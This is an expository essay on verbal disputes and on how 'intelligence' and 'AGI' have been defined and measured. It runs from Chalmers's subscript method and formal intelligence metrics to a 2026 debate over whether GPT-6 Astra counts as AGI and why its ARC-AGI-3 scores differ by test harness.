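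He thinks such cases are rare. If two people agree about a vehicle's wheels, engine, size and use but still disagree about whether it is a car, they disagree only about the word. His candidates for bedrock concepts include consciousness, some kinds of "ought", some logical and mathematical concepts, existence, and perhaps explanation. In the article he also lists concepts of space and time, but in slides for a talk, also called *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress*, he says he doesn't think they belong on the list.

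Chalmers admits that he has no foolproof way to tell whether a concept is bedrock. If a concept keeps turning up in analyses of other concepts and resists analysis itself, that is some evidence that it is. But philosophers disagree about the best-known candidates. Daniel Dennett argued that once people have settled what a creature can perceive, report and so on, there is no further question about whether it is conscious. On his view, two people who agree about everything a mouse can do, but not about whether it is conscious, are having a verbal dispute. They may be having one of the deepest disputes there is if Chalmers is right.

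The method can't always separate verbal disputes from real ones. Two people who argue over which version of "physicalism", the view that everything is physical, is really physicalism can, like Nadia's advisers, agree about everything else and be unable to state what remains without the disputed word. Chalmers grants that the two cases have the same structure. He calls the physicalism dispute verbal and the advisers' dispute real because nothing important seems to depend on the answer to the first. Most people would probably agree with him about both, but they would be relying on their own sense of what matters rather than on the method.

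### How far to trust the verdict

The second step is also circular. To find a sentence over which people disagree "non-verbally", one must already be able to recognise a dispute that isn't verbal. Chalmers concedes this. He offers the method as a rule of thumb for using clear cases to judge unclear ones, and doesn't claim that it defines a verbal dispute or works mechanically. That is enough for the argument about Oswald, since the question of whether he had help is clearly about more than words. The method doesn't help when the new dispute is as doubtful as the old one and people have no clearer words to try.

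Finding a suitable S′ is also better evidence than failing to find one, because the people who failed may not have looked hard enough. James quotes the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald on a long quarrel about certain compounds. Some chemists thought that an unstable hydrogen atom moved back and forth inside them, and others thought that they were mixtures of two substances. Ostwald was sure that no experiment could come out differently depending on who was right. He compared the chemists to people arguing about whether a brownie or an elf makes dough rise. Chemists later isolated both substances from some of these mixtures, so experiments could bear on the dispute.

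Cohnitz objects to the definition as well as the method. Chalmers assumes that people who use a word have beliefs about its meaning, even if they have never put them into words. But young children use many words competently before they can think about words and meanings. And Guido, if asked, would say that "billion" means a billion, which is true. Cohnitz would rather look at how people are disposed to apply a word to real and imagined cases, which comes close to asking what concept they have. This seems an improvement, and it doesn't greatly change how to carry out the method. Chalmers himself suggests a looser test that avoids the problem, which is whether the two people would agree about the sentence if they agreed about the word's meaning.

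Cohnitz's main complaint is that bedrock lets philosophers "off the hook too easily". He borrows an example from Chalmers, in which a human and a Martian look at two apples on a table. The human says there are two objects on the table, but the Martian says there are three, because Martians also count the pair as an object. They can try the subscript gambit and agree that there are two human-objects and three Martian-objects. But they may still disagree about whether the pair really exists as an extra thing.

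If both sides share existence as a bedrock concept, their dispute is real. Cohnitz thinks they may instead have two different basic concepts of existence, and neither side may be able to acquire the other's. They would then be talking past each other, and choosing different words would not reveal it. He calls this a deep conceptual disagreement, as opposed to a shallow one, which disappears once people distinguish their meanings. Philosophers tend to argue about fundamental things, so on Chalmers's view many of their disputes would almost automatically count as real.

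Chalmers, however, holds that people can share a bedrock concept and still apply it very differently. One community might say that only humans are conscious and another that flies are, and both might mean the same thing by "conscious". Cohnitz's explanation is also possible, and he admits that identifying a deep conceptual disagreement would take evidence from outside the method. It is therefore safest to treat a claim to have reached bedrock as a sign that the method hasn't settled whether the dispute is verbal. Chalmers himself says that when people run out of words, they have to decide this in some other way.

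Miranda Vilchis (2021), in *More than merely verbal disputes*, argues that the division into "verbal" and "real" is too coarse, because people may differ over words, concepts or objects. Two people might use "kangaroo" for exactly the same animals. Both think of them as Australian mammals with powerful hind legs and strong tails, but only one person's concept includes being a marsupial. If they argue over whether kangaroos are marsupials, it is hard to say whether they disagree about a concept or about the animals. The method of elimination still works well enough here. They can point to one of the animals and ask whether females of its kind carry their young in a pouch. If they disagree about that, they have a factual question to investigate. The finer distinctions seem more useful for explaining how such a dispute began.

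Philosophers sometimes dismiss a whole subject by calling its disputes "merely verbal." Hirsch (2005), in *Physical-Object Ontology, Verbal Disputes, and Common Sense*, argues that typical philosophical disputes about physical objects are merely verbal. He imagines two communities, each talking like one side of the dispute, and argues that both would speak the truth in their own languages. The human and the Martian would presumably both be right in this sense. Belleri (2018), in *Two Species of Merely Verbal Disputes*, tests this kind of objection on the debate over how material things make up larger ones and finds it less decisive than one might expect.

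Knoll (2021), in *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited*, explains why people who talk past each other need not be discussing an empty question. Guido and Fozzy talk past each other about how many people live on earth, which is a perfectly good question. People can also really disagree about an empty question. "Bachelor" might mean any unmarried man, or only one who is free to marry, and neither meaning is clearly better. For people who know the pope's situation, whether he is a bachelor depends on an arbitrary choice between the two. But if Ada says he is a bachelor, and Bertie says he isn't because he thinks the pope has a wife, they really disagree, and Bertie is wrong.

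## "Intelligence" put through the technique

Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at the AI research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, applied the technique to "intelligence" in *Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"* (2011). He opens with an argument between Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who had said on a panel that no machine could be intelligent because it was only a machine. Yudkowsky asked whether that would still be true of a program that rewrote itself, flew to another star and built an enormous structure there. They could have agreed about everything such a program would do and still disagreed about whether to call it intelligent.

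Muehlhauser suggests that people in this position talk about "analytic ability" or "problem-solving ability" instead. Yudkowsky's rules forbid short synonyms like these, and Lanier could have denied that a machine had analytic ability for the same reason. But Muehlhauser's own replacement goes much further.

Muehlhauser adopts Legg and Hutter's summary of what their collected definitions have in common: the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. He thinks this ability let humans dominate other species. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a person who has watched both can build a dam with a honeycomb structure. Watson, the IBM program that beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, lacks this range and would be helpless in a lake.

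Then he raises an objection. If Bill Gates gave him ten billion dollars, he could achieve many more goals in many more environments, but he doubts that anyone would say his intelligence had gone up. He therefore divides by what the agent has to work with:

intelligence = optimization power / resources used

"Optimization power" here means the agent's ability to get what it wants across many environments. He calls the whole thing "efficient cross-domain optimization", Yudkowsky's phrase from 2008. It doesn't matter to him whether this matches the reader's own idea of intelligence, because he has said what he means. But "intelligence" is shorter, so he goes back to using it and asks readers to take it to mean the longer phrase.

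Muehlhauser doesn't say how to put a number on either half of the fraction. Other people had tried.

### Adding up every environment

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter turned their one-sentence definition into a formula. They imagine an agent acting in an environment that returns an observation and a reward after each action. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and earns a dollar each time it is right. It should always guess one if the coins are fair, but if they are biased, a capable agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

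The agent's score is

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

where *π* is the agent, *μ* is an environment, and *V* is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K* is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The sum runs over every environment of this kind that a computer could in principle simulate. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so one with a ten-bit description counts for 1/1,024 and one with a twenty-bit description for about a millionth.

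Some weighting is unavoidable, because infinitely many environments can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because they think an intelligent agent uses Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces those four numbers but gives 58 as the fifth, which a test marker would not accept. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

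By this measure, Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, has very little intelligence. It plays chess superbly, but chess is a fairly complex environment with a tiny weight, and Deep Blue does badly in almost every other environment. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards after each observation, picks the best one nine times out of ten and otherwise acts at random. That program would lose every game of chess, but it can learn simple patterns in nearly any environment.

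Muehlhauser's objection about the ten billion dollars applies to Legg and Hutter's verbal definition but not to their formula. In the formula, an agent is only a rule for choosing the next action based on what has happened so far. Money is part of the environment, and every agent faces the same environments, so the ten billion dollars would not change the score.

A bigger brain, unlike more money, changes how the agent chooses. Legg and Hutter thought a definition of intelligence shouldn't correct for brain size, and they called resource limits in a definition "superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, people wouldn't consider it more intelligent than the human just because it did so with a much smaller brain. If brain tissue counts as a resource, Muehlhauser's fraction makes the rat several hundred times more intelligent. In ordinary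 usage, people seem to make allowances for what an agent owns, which fits Muehlhauser's definition, but not for its physical makeup, which fits Legg and Hutter's.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute *K* for every environment. Legg and Hutter accept this and compare their formula to the mathematical definition of a random sequence, since people can test sequences for randomness only imperfectly. They suggest estimating the score from a sample of environments, and Legg and Veness (2011) worked on building a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

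### Counting bits

Yudkowsky's approach, in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), is to ask how hard it would be to get an equally good result by luck. It requires a ranking of the possible outcomes from the agent's point of view and some way of counting them. If *N* outcomes are possible, and *n* of them are at least as good as the one the agent achieved, its optimization power in bits is

log₂(*N* / *n*)

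An outcome among the best 1 in 1,024 scores 10 bits, and one among the best 1 in a million scores 19.9. The worst outcome scores 0 because every outcome is at least as good.

Suppose a librarian puts ten books in alphabetical order. Ten books can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, and only one is alphabetical, so she has achieved 21.8 bits of optimisation. This assumes that every order was equally likely without her. If the last reader was careful, so that the books had an even chance of already being in order, the same result would count as only 1 bit. *How to measure optimisation power* raises this difficulty when it asks what exactly a "random try" is. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review of Yudkowsky's measure and its rivals, makes the assumption explicit by starting with the probabilities of the outcomes if the agent does nothing or takes some default action.

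Bits also don't measure difficulty in the everyday sense. One of Yudkowsky's readers compared two tasks that each require a string of ten million zeros and ones. In the first, no two neighbouring digits may differ. Only all zeros and all ones qualify, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the string has to be a music file that sounds nice. Far more strings qualify, so success counts as fewer bits, even though writing a good song is much harder than writing a row of zeros. Yudkowsky replied that the row of zeros seems easy only because people see the answer at once. Someone who could only try strings at random and hear "yes" or "no" would find a song first. He is right about that, but it means optimization power measures how rare a result is, not how much thought went into it.

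The economist Robin Hanson asked how any of this differed from wealth and power, which also help people achieve unlikely things. Muehlhauser raised the same objection three years later. Yudkowsky answered Hanson by proposing to divide by the resources used, which Hanson said made little sense. Within two days Yudkowsky had largely conceded the point. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), he calls the division "handwaving", a way of reminding people to pay attention to resources rather than a calculation anyone could do.

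Yudkowsky's own example shows the problem with dividing bits by computing operations. One mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion operations, and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion operations, but Yudkowsky thought the 80-bit mind was probably better designed. The arithmetic strongly supports him. A 40-bit result is one in about 1.1 trillion, so blind guessing would do about as well as the first mind if each guess took one operation. Doubling the number of guesses adds only one bit, so reaching 80 bits by guessing would take more than a trillion trillion operations, compared with the second mind's two trillion.

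Yudkowsky still wanted to take resources into account somehow. Evolution has produced remarkable designs, but it took billions of years, and he didn't want a definition that made it look as intelligent as a human engineer. He thought he might have to settle for comparing only minds that use the same resources. That would give a partial ordering, in which some pairs of minds can't be ranked. Muehlhauser's essay includes the division but doesn't mention these doubts.

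### Learning from little

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet also defines intelligence as a kind of efficiency, but he is much more specific about the resources. For him, a system's intelligence is how efficiently it acquires new skills over some range of tasks, given what it knew at the start and how much practice it had. He argues that skill alone is little evidence of intelligence, because developers can increase it as much as they like by building in knowledge or supplying more training data.

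Chollet measures all this with program lengths, as Legg and Hutter do. Suppose the shortest program that solves a task is 1,000 bits long. If a system's built-in knowledge supplies all but 200 of those bits, its "priors" for the task are 0.8. Its "experience" is the relevant new information it receives during practice, again as a fraction of the 1,000 bits. The remaining quantity is generalisation difficulty, or how far the test goes beyond the practice:

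*K*(test solution, given practice solution) / *K*(test solution)

The top line is the length of the shortest program that turns the simplest perfect solution to the practice problems into one that also works on the test. In one of Chollet's examples, which uses points on a line, the system learns during practice that −0.75 is a "no" and 0.15 is a "yes". The simplest rule that fits both is that positive numbers are "yes". The test point is −0.1, which is also a "yes", so this rule fails. A longer program that stores both practice points and copies the answer of the nearer one gets it right.

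In simplified form, a system's score on a task it learns to solve is the generalisation difficulty divided by the sum of priors and experience. If the difficulty is 0.5, a system with priors of 0.1 and experience of 0.1 scores 2.5, while one that needed priors of 0.8 and experience of 0.2 to reach the same skill scores 0.5. Chollet then averages over tasks, weighting each by how much people value it.

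Chollet admits that these values are subjective, and he doesn't try to avoid that. Legg and Hutter wanted a scale that favoured no species, but Chollet thinks nobody can measure intelligence without first choosing a range of tasks, and that the only sensible choice at present is the range that matters to humans. Human abilities are specialised too: people pack shapes well in two dimensions, less well in three and hardly at all in four. They are good at finding a short route through a handful of points, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb. Chollet says his is not the "one true" definition. He wanted one that researchers could use to build tests, and he designed a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI, to go with it.

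Tom, who won't call a program intelligent unless it learns, would probably approve of this. But for simplicity, Chollet assumes that a system starts each new task with only its built-in knowledge and keeps nothing from the last one. The program that Tom and Ines argue about could therefore get a high score by learning the card game quickly on Monday, even if it had forgotten everything by Tuesday. Chollet notes that his definitions could be extended to cover learning that lasts, and Tom would need that extended version.

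In *On a measure of intelligence*, Gurevich (2024) likes the idea of skill-acquisition efficiency but doubts that it covers everything people mean by "intelligence". When he asked the computer scientist Leslie Valiant for an opinion, Valiant replied that Chollet has a model, but that it isn't clear what real phenomenon the model describes. Valiant added that intelligence is a sprawling concept, and that some parts of it, such as whatever IQ tests measure, seem inseparable from the word.

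### Two agents

An invented example shows how much depends on the details. Agents A and B each work in four domains, and the table gives their optimization power in bits.

| | Domain 1 | Domain 2 | Domain 3 | Domain 4 | Average | Resources used | Average per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Agent B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |

Agent A gets a 1-in-4,096 result in its one good domain and the worst possible result in the others. Agent B gets a 1-in-16 result in every domain. B has the higher average, 4 to A's 3. After dividing by resources, A leads by 3 to 0.5, so Muehlhauser's formula makes it six times as intelligent. This is an odd result for a definition with "cross-domain" in its name. A specialist that uses few enough resources can outscore any generalist, because the score rises without limit as resource use falls, and an agent can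 get a good average from a single domain.

Someone who cares about breadth could score each agent by its worst domain. B would then win by 4 to 0 before any division and by 0.5 to 0 after it. Both the average and the minimum are reasonable readings of Muehlhauser's phrase "a wide range of environments".

The domains might also have different weights. A's average is 12 times domain 1's share of the total weight, and B's is always 4, so A leads whenever that share is more than a third. Legg and Hutter's rule halves a domain's weight for each extra bit in its description. If domains 1 to 4 have descriptions of 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, their weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and A wins by 6 to 4. If domain 1 has one of the 3-bit descriptions instead, A averages 1.5 and loses.

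"Resources" is equally ambiguous. The table has a single column for them, but real agents use time, electricity, memory and money. If A used one hour and eight units of electricity, and B used eight hours and one unit, A would lead by 3 to 0.5 per hour, but B would lead by 4 to 0.375 per unit of electricity. Market prices could combine these resources into one figure. Yudkowsky considered this but objected that it leaves the valuing to hedge funds and doesn't help anyone who wants to know how intelligent a whole economy is.

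Hanson suggested finding out how an agent's results change as its resources change, a relationship economists call a production function. This would be more informative than any of the ratios. It could show, for example, that A plays even better chess with eight units but still sinks in the lake, and that B can do nothing with one unit. But the result would be a set of curves, and if two agents' curves crossed, there would be no general answer to which was more intelligent.

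### The choice of machine

Legg and Hutter's formula still requires a choice, even though it includes every environment and fixes all the weights. The weights depend on the lengths of programs, and a program's length depends on the language it is written in. That language comes from a "reference machine", an idealised computer that runs the programs, and someone has to choose the machine.

Any such machine can imitate any other with the help of a translation program, so switching machines changes *K* by no more than the length of the translator. For many purposes a difference of, say, ten bits hardly matters, since a description of a million bits is still about a million bits long. But *K* is an exponent in the formula, so ten bits can multiply or divide an environment's weight by 1,024. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a new machine could change the ranking of agents, but they expected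 the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple. Hibbard (2008) showed that the measure is biased unless the machine is restricted in some way.

Hutter later helped to show how bad the problem could be. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) imagine an environment in which one first move brings the maximum reward for ever and any other brings nothing for ever. They choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the weight. Every agent that happens to make the lucky move scores more than 0.999, and every other agent scores less than 0.001. The machine doesn't have to be very exotic, since leaving 0.1 per cent for all the other environments amounts to adding about ten bits to their descriptions.

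With similar tricks, Leike and Hutter can give nearly any agent whatever score they like. On one reference machine, an agent that does nothing scores almost as high as possible. On another, the score is close to zero for AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed and that gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

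That may slightly overstate the problem in practice. They built these machines to cause trouble and call them unnatural, and their proofs don't show that two ordinary programming languages would disagree about whether a person is more intelligent than a thermostat. However, nobody has found a satisfactory way to say which machines are natural. One attempt was to rank machines by how easily they could imitate one another, but the mathematics had no solution. The choice of machine is most likely to matter in close cases like that of A and B, which are the cases people want a measure to decide.

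Chollet's definition has the same weakness. Gurevich takes a task whose generalisation difficulty is 1/100, because the two program lengths in the fraction are 1 bit and 100 bits. In a language that adds a million bits to both lengths, the difficulty becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost 1. By this measure, the same task goes from requiring next to no generalisation to requiring nearly as much as possible. Gurevich doesn't think this damages Chollet's approach much, because the approach never really depended on the formula.

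### Back to the old word

Muehlhauser's exercise cleared up some things. A reader who accepts his phrase can no longer object, as Lanier did, that a machine is only a machine, because a machine can steer events towards a goal as well as anything else can. The phrase also made explicit the choice of whether to make allowances for resources, and people can argue about rats and billionaires without using the word "intelligence".

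By Yudkowsky's rules, though, he stopped too early. "Efficient cross-domain optimization" is a new label, and readers can repeat it without being able to say what counts as a resource or how many domains are enough. The last rule was to ban any word in the description that causes trouble, and "efficient" and "cross-domain" both do. Ines and Tom could both adopt the phrase and still disagree. Ines would point to the program's results in mathematics and software. Tom would count every repeat of Monday's lesson as a use of resources and call the program hopelessly inefficient.

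Going back to the word "intelligence" was riskier still. In a paper on machine ethics, Muehlhauser and Helm describe research finding that people expect an intelligent person to be energetic and careful, and not dishonest or unreliable, though these associations vary between cultures. Muehlhauser's definition, "efficient cross-domain optimization", doesn't imply honesty or care. A reader who has accepted this definition may well forget it after a few pages and trust a highly "intelligent" machine more than the definition justifies. Replacing a vague concept with a more exact one, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called explication, can be very useful, but it keeps the old word and its associations.

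Another possibility is to use a separate word for each facet of intelligence. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) imagines a language that does this by adding subscripts to "intelligence", which is close to Chalmers's subscript gambit. Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, thinks experts have given such different verdicts on AI because each had a different facet in mind. For example, researchers who studied GPT-4, a language model from 2023, thought it could be considered an early, incomplete version of artificial general intelligence. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton believes that language models are intelligent and understand language as people do. Another pioneer, Yann LeCun, has said that AI systems are not as smart as a house cat, because they are bad at planning and reasoning and don't understand the world.

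He is probably partly right, but Hinton and LeCun also seem to disagree about what the systems can do. If one says that language models understand the world and the other says they don't, separate subscripts for "performance" and "reasoning" won't reconcile them. They would first have to taboo "understand", a word Nguyen himself says is as troublesome as "intelligence". He expects labels only to make such disagreements more precise, not to end them, and he leaves the question of whether AI systems really reason to experiment and theory.

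The labels would also have to distinguish what different speakers mean. Nguyen lists six groups of features, including reasoning and abstraction, goal achievement and planning, efficiency under resource constraints, and "learning and problem-solving". Ines cares about problem-solving and Tom cares about learning, so if each group had one label, they would both use the same one.

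## The argument over whether AGI has arrived

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released the language model GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, had arrived. AGI means AI of broad ability, and the people who popularised the term wanted to replace "artificial intelligence", which had lost its meaning. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, recounts that by about 2000 people were calling chess programs and spam filters "artificial intelligence". Some researchers who still wanted to build a thinking machine needed a title for a book, and Shane Legg proposed "artificial general intelligence" in a discussion that included Yudkowsky. They later learned that the physicist Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in 1997. The researchers never settled how capable such a machine had to be.

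OpenAI president Greg Brockman didn't settle the question either. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes him at the press briefing calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and then a "mission concept or spiritual concept", before ending with "Welcome to the AGI era." *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that he also said "I think we're there" but left readers to decide for themselves. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said he thought the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold".

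Three days after the release, Nvidia's chief, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. Nvidia made the chips that OpenAI used to train Astra. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, notes that in March Huang had defined AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, a test he left out of the September post. Between those two statements, he told investors that the milestone was senseless, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. The AI critic Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI, which he plainly does, though that doesn't make him wrong.

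It is hard to say what would prove Brockman or Huang wrong. The AGI Society, a research association with its own conference and journal, compared Astra's results with the tests for AGI that researchers have proposed over the years. The society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither man had given a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no test is generally accepted.

Three OpenAI executives gave different answers within about ten days on whether AGI had arrived. Huxiu reports that the chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company wasn't quite there but would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. The chief research officer, Mark Chen, said the company was 80 per cent of the way there. All three presumably knew what the company's models could do, so they were probably defining AGI differently.

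### What the definitions count

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) sorts definitions of AGI by what they count as an achievement. Under some definitions, a system qualifies if it beats an educated adult at enough tasks. *Levels of AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, also starts from tasks, but grades how well a system performs separately from how wide a range of tasks it covers. OpenAI's charter uses economic output, defining AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work".

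Other definitions compare a system with a person one ability at a time. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and thirty-two co-authors defined AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and took their list of abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence. They found that year's models strong on knowledge but very weak at storing long-term memories. Chollet and ARC Prize, the foundation that runs his puzzles, define AGI as a system that could learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

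The program that Ines and Tom argued about, which proves theorems but has to relearn the same card game every Tuesday, would do well on the first kind of definition. It would fail Hendrycks's because of its memory. Whether it met OpenAI's would depend on how many jobs can be done without remembering the previous day. Under ARC Prize's definition, how quickly it first learned the game would matter most.

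Aguilera Briones applied each kind of definition to the strong claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

| What the definition counts | When a system is AGI | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | It beats an educated adult at many cognitive tasks | AGI |
| Level and breadth | It does a wide range of tasks at least as well as a typical skilled adult | Not AGI |
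| Economic output | It outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Undecided without evidence that it can replace workers |
| Profile of abilities | It matches a well-educated adult on each broad ability | Not AGI |
| Learning efficiency | It acquires new skills as efficiently as a person | Not AGI |

The claim held under only one of the five definitions. (Aguilera Briones also considered a sixth position, whose supporters reject the yes-or-no question.) That one match is unsurprising, because the claim is about performance on many tasks and the definition measures exactly that. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. But the exercise does expose a trick in the claim. The phrase "well-educated adult" comes from the demanding definition that Hendrycks and his co-authors proposed, and a speaker who borrows it without checking each ability gets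 the prestige of that definition while applying a much easier standard.

Aguilera Briones points out that the definition used to certify the claim, "better than the average human at cognitive tasks", doesn't specify which humans, which tasks or what conditions. It also doesn't specify how often the system has to succeed. Huxiu reports that Astra can work on its own for 12 hours if a 50 per cent success rate is enough, but for only 70 minutes if the rate has to be 80 per cent.

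The verdict on learning efficiency has become outdated fastest. It relied partly on an earlier set of Chollet's puzzles, on which the best competition entry of 2025 scored 24 per cent. Astra has since taken a harder test.

### One benchmark, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two best scores for Astra on the same games, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent.

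The difference comes from the harness, the software that shows the model the game and passes its moves back. ARC Prize's standard harness works the same way for every company's models and lets Astra carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. The other harness, called the provider adapter, also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. The choice of harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7 per cent through the adapter with its reasoning setting at "none". That is 34 points more than it scored through the standard harness at the maximum setting.

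Changing the harness raises other models' scores too. Strands Agents, a team that makes such software, reports in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* that it got 99.95 per cent from Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16. Comparing models across harnesses is therefore a mistake, and many people made it in September. They compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored on the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on that harness, which is still an enormous improvement.

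Both of Astra's scores are correct, and each has some merit as a measure of learning. People who play the games remember what they were thinking a move ago, and they would also play badly if they forgot everything except a page of notes, so the adapter may give the fairer comparison with humans. But the standard harness treats all models alike, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. Choosing between the scores requires deciding whether "Astra" means the model alone or the model with its usual software, which further testing would not settle.

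Testing did settle another question, a factual one about whether AI would go on needing more actions than people even after it learned to win the games. Before the launch, ARC Prize predicted that it would. To measure human performance, it had about 500 members of the public play the games and took the median number of actions for each level among those who finished. Through the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human median on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize acknowledges that its prediction failed.

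It still doesn't call Astra an AGI. ARC Prize had announced at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove that AGI had arrived, because the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite goals. The count of actions also leaves out whatever the player learned beforehand. Joscha Bach, who worked on AGI before it was fashionable, complains in Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to train on the entire internet. Astra learns faster than people do if practice means moves in the game, but far more slowly if practice includes all the text Astra trained on.

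### A general factor in the machines

Psychologists have used "general intelligence" for over a century to describe the tendency of scores on different tests to rise and fall together. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) looks for the same pattern in language models by treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a subtest. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models, released between 2019 and 2025, on 14 benchmarks. More than half the scores were missing, but 19 models had results on all five benchmarks in his core battery.

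The first principal component accounted for 90 per cent of the variance in those five tests, far above the usual share in human samples. Five tests would give that figure if every pair correlated at 0.875. The earlier estimate of 66 per cent for language models came from a much larger sample, the 591 models that David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed across 12 benchmarks in a study published in 2024. They concluded that the scores showed achievement rather than intelligence, because the models seemed to draw on what they had learned and gave little evidence of solving unfamiliar problems. They suggested the name "artificial general achievement".

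A strong general factor is easy to produce in a sample like Krakauer's. Vocabulary, running speed and shoe size would all correlate in a group of children aged 5 to 15 unless the tester adjusted for age, because all three increase as children get older. IQ tests avoid this problem by comparing people with others of their own age. Even the models in Krakauer's core battery span more than two years of very rapid progress, and the later ones are better at nearly everything. He recognises the problem, and adds that the models learn from much the same text and that companies work to improve their scores on well-known benchmarks.

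Splitting the models by period reduces the effect of progress but leaves very few models in each group. On a battery of four benchmarks, the first component explained 92 per cent of the variance among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, 80 per cent among the next seven, and 64 per cent among the four most recent. Krakauer thinks models may have begun to specialise, some in long chains of reasoning and others in recall, though he says four models are too few to confirm it. Four models can't show much, because even if their scores were random, the first component would still explain about 60 per cent of the variance on average.

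Krakauer argues that a claim to be approaching AGI should be a claim about these correlations, namely that one component is coming to account for performance on every task. That seems wrong, because the correlations describe how models differ from one another, not what any of them can do. A group of very weak models would have a strong general factor if the better ones were slightly better at everything. If every model got full marks on every benchmark, their scores wouldn't vary, so there would be no general factor.

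### Without the word

If nobody in the September dispute could say "AGI", "general intelligence" or "human-level", some of the disagreements would disappear. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that AGI came with the first large language models, because they could do an open-ended range of things that nobody had trained them to do. Bach thinks today's models don't qualify, because a better system would be more compact and would learn more from less text. Without the label, each can accept what the other says, because Agüera y Arcas is describing the range of things the models can do and Bach is describing how much size and text they need to do them.

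The disagreement between Brockman and his interviewer at Stratechery only partly disappears. The interviewer connected AGI with ongoing learning and wondered whether it was enough for a model to write things down and read them later. Brockman regarded where a system stores its memories as a detail. They agree that models keep notes and that the notes help a great deal. They might still disagree about whether there are skills a model can't learn from notes, however good the notes are, and researchers could look for such skills. Tom would also have to decide whether the program had learned the card game if it wrote down the rules on Monday and played from its notes on Tuesday.

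Ben Goertzel, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that Astra does nothing he couldn't do himself, though it works faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. "Creative spark" needs tabooing too. If it means finding things that no person has found, the AGI Society's report describes a relevant case. Within days of Astra's release, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had formalised and checked it. If the proof survives independent scrutiny, some AI may have a creative spark in this sense, even if Astra doesn't.

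The disagreements most likely to survive tabooing the term are those already written as predictions. Marcus and Miles Brundage, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, drew up ten tasks for AI to attempt by the end of 2027. They agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence that a system was general. The tasks include laughing at the right moments in a film, mastering a new video game within hours and writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar. Very few well-educated adults could write that screenplay, though Roytburg presents the list as a way of making the "well-educated adult" tangible. The list is still useful because two people who can't agree on what AGI is can each predict how many of the ten tasks AI will manage, then compare their predictions with the result.

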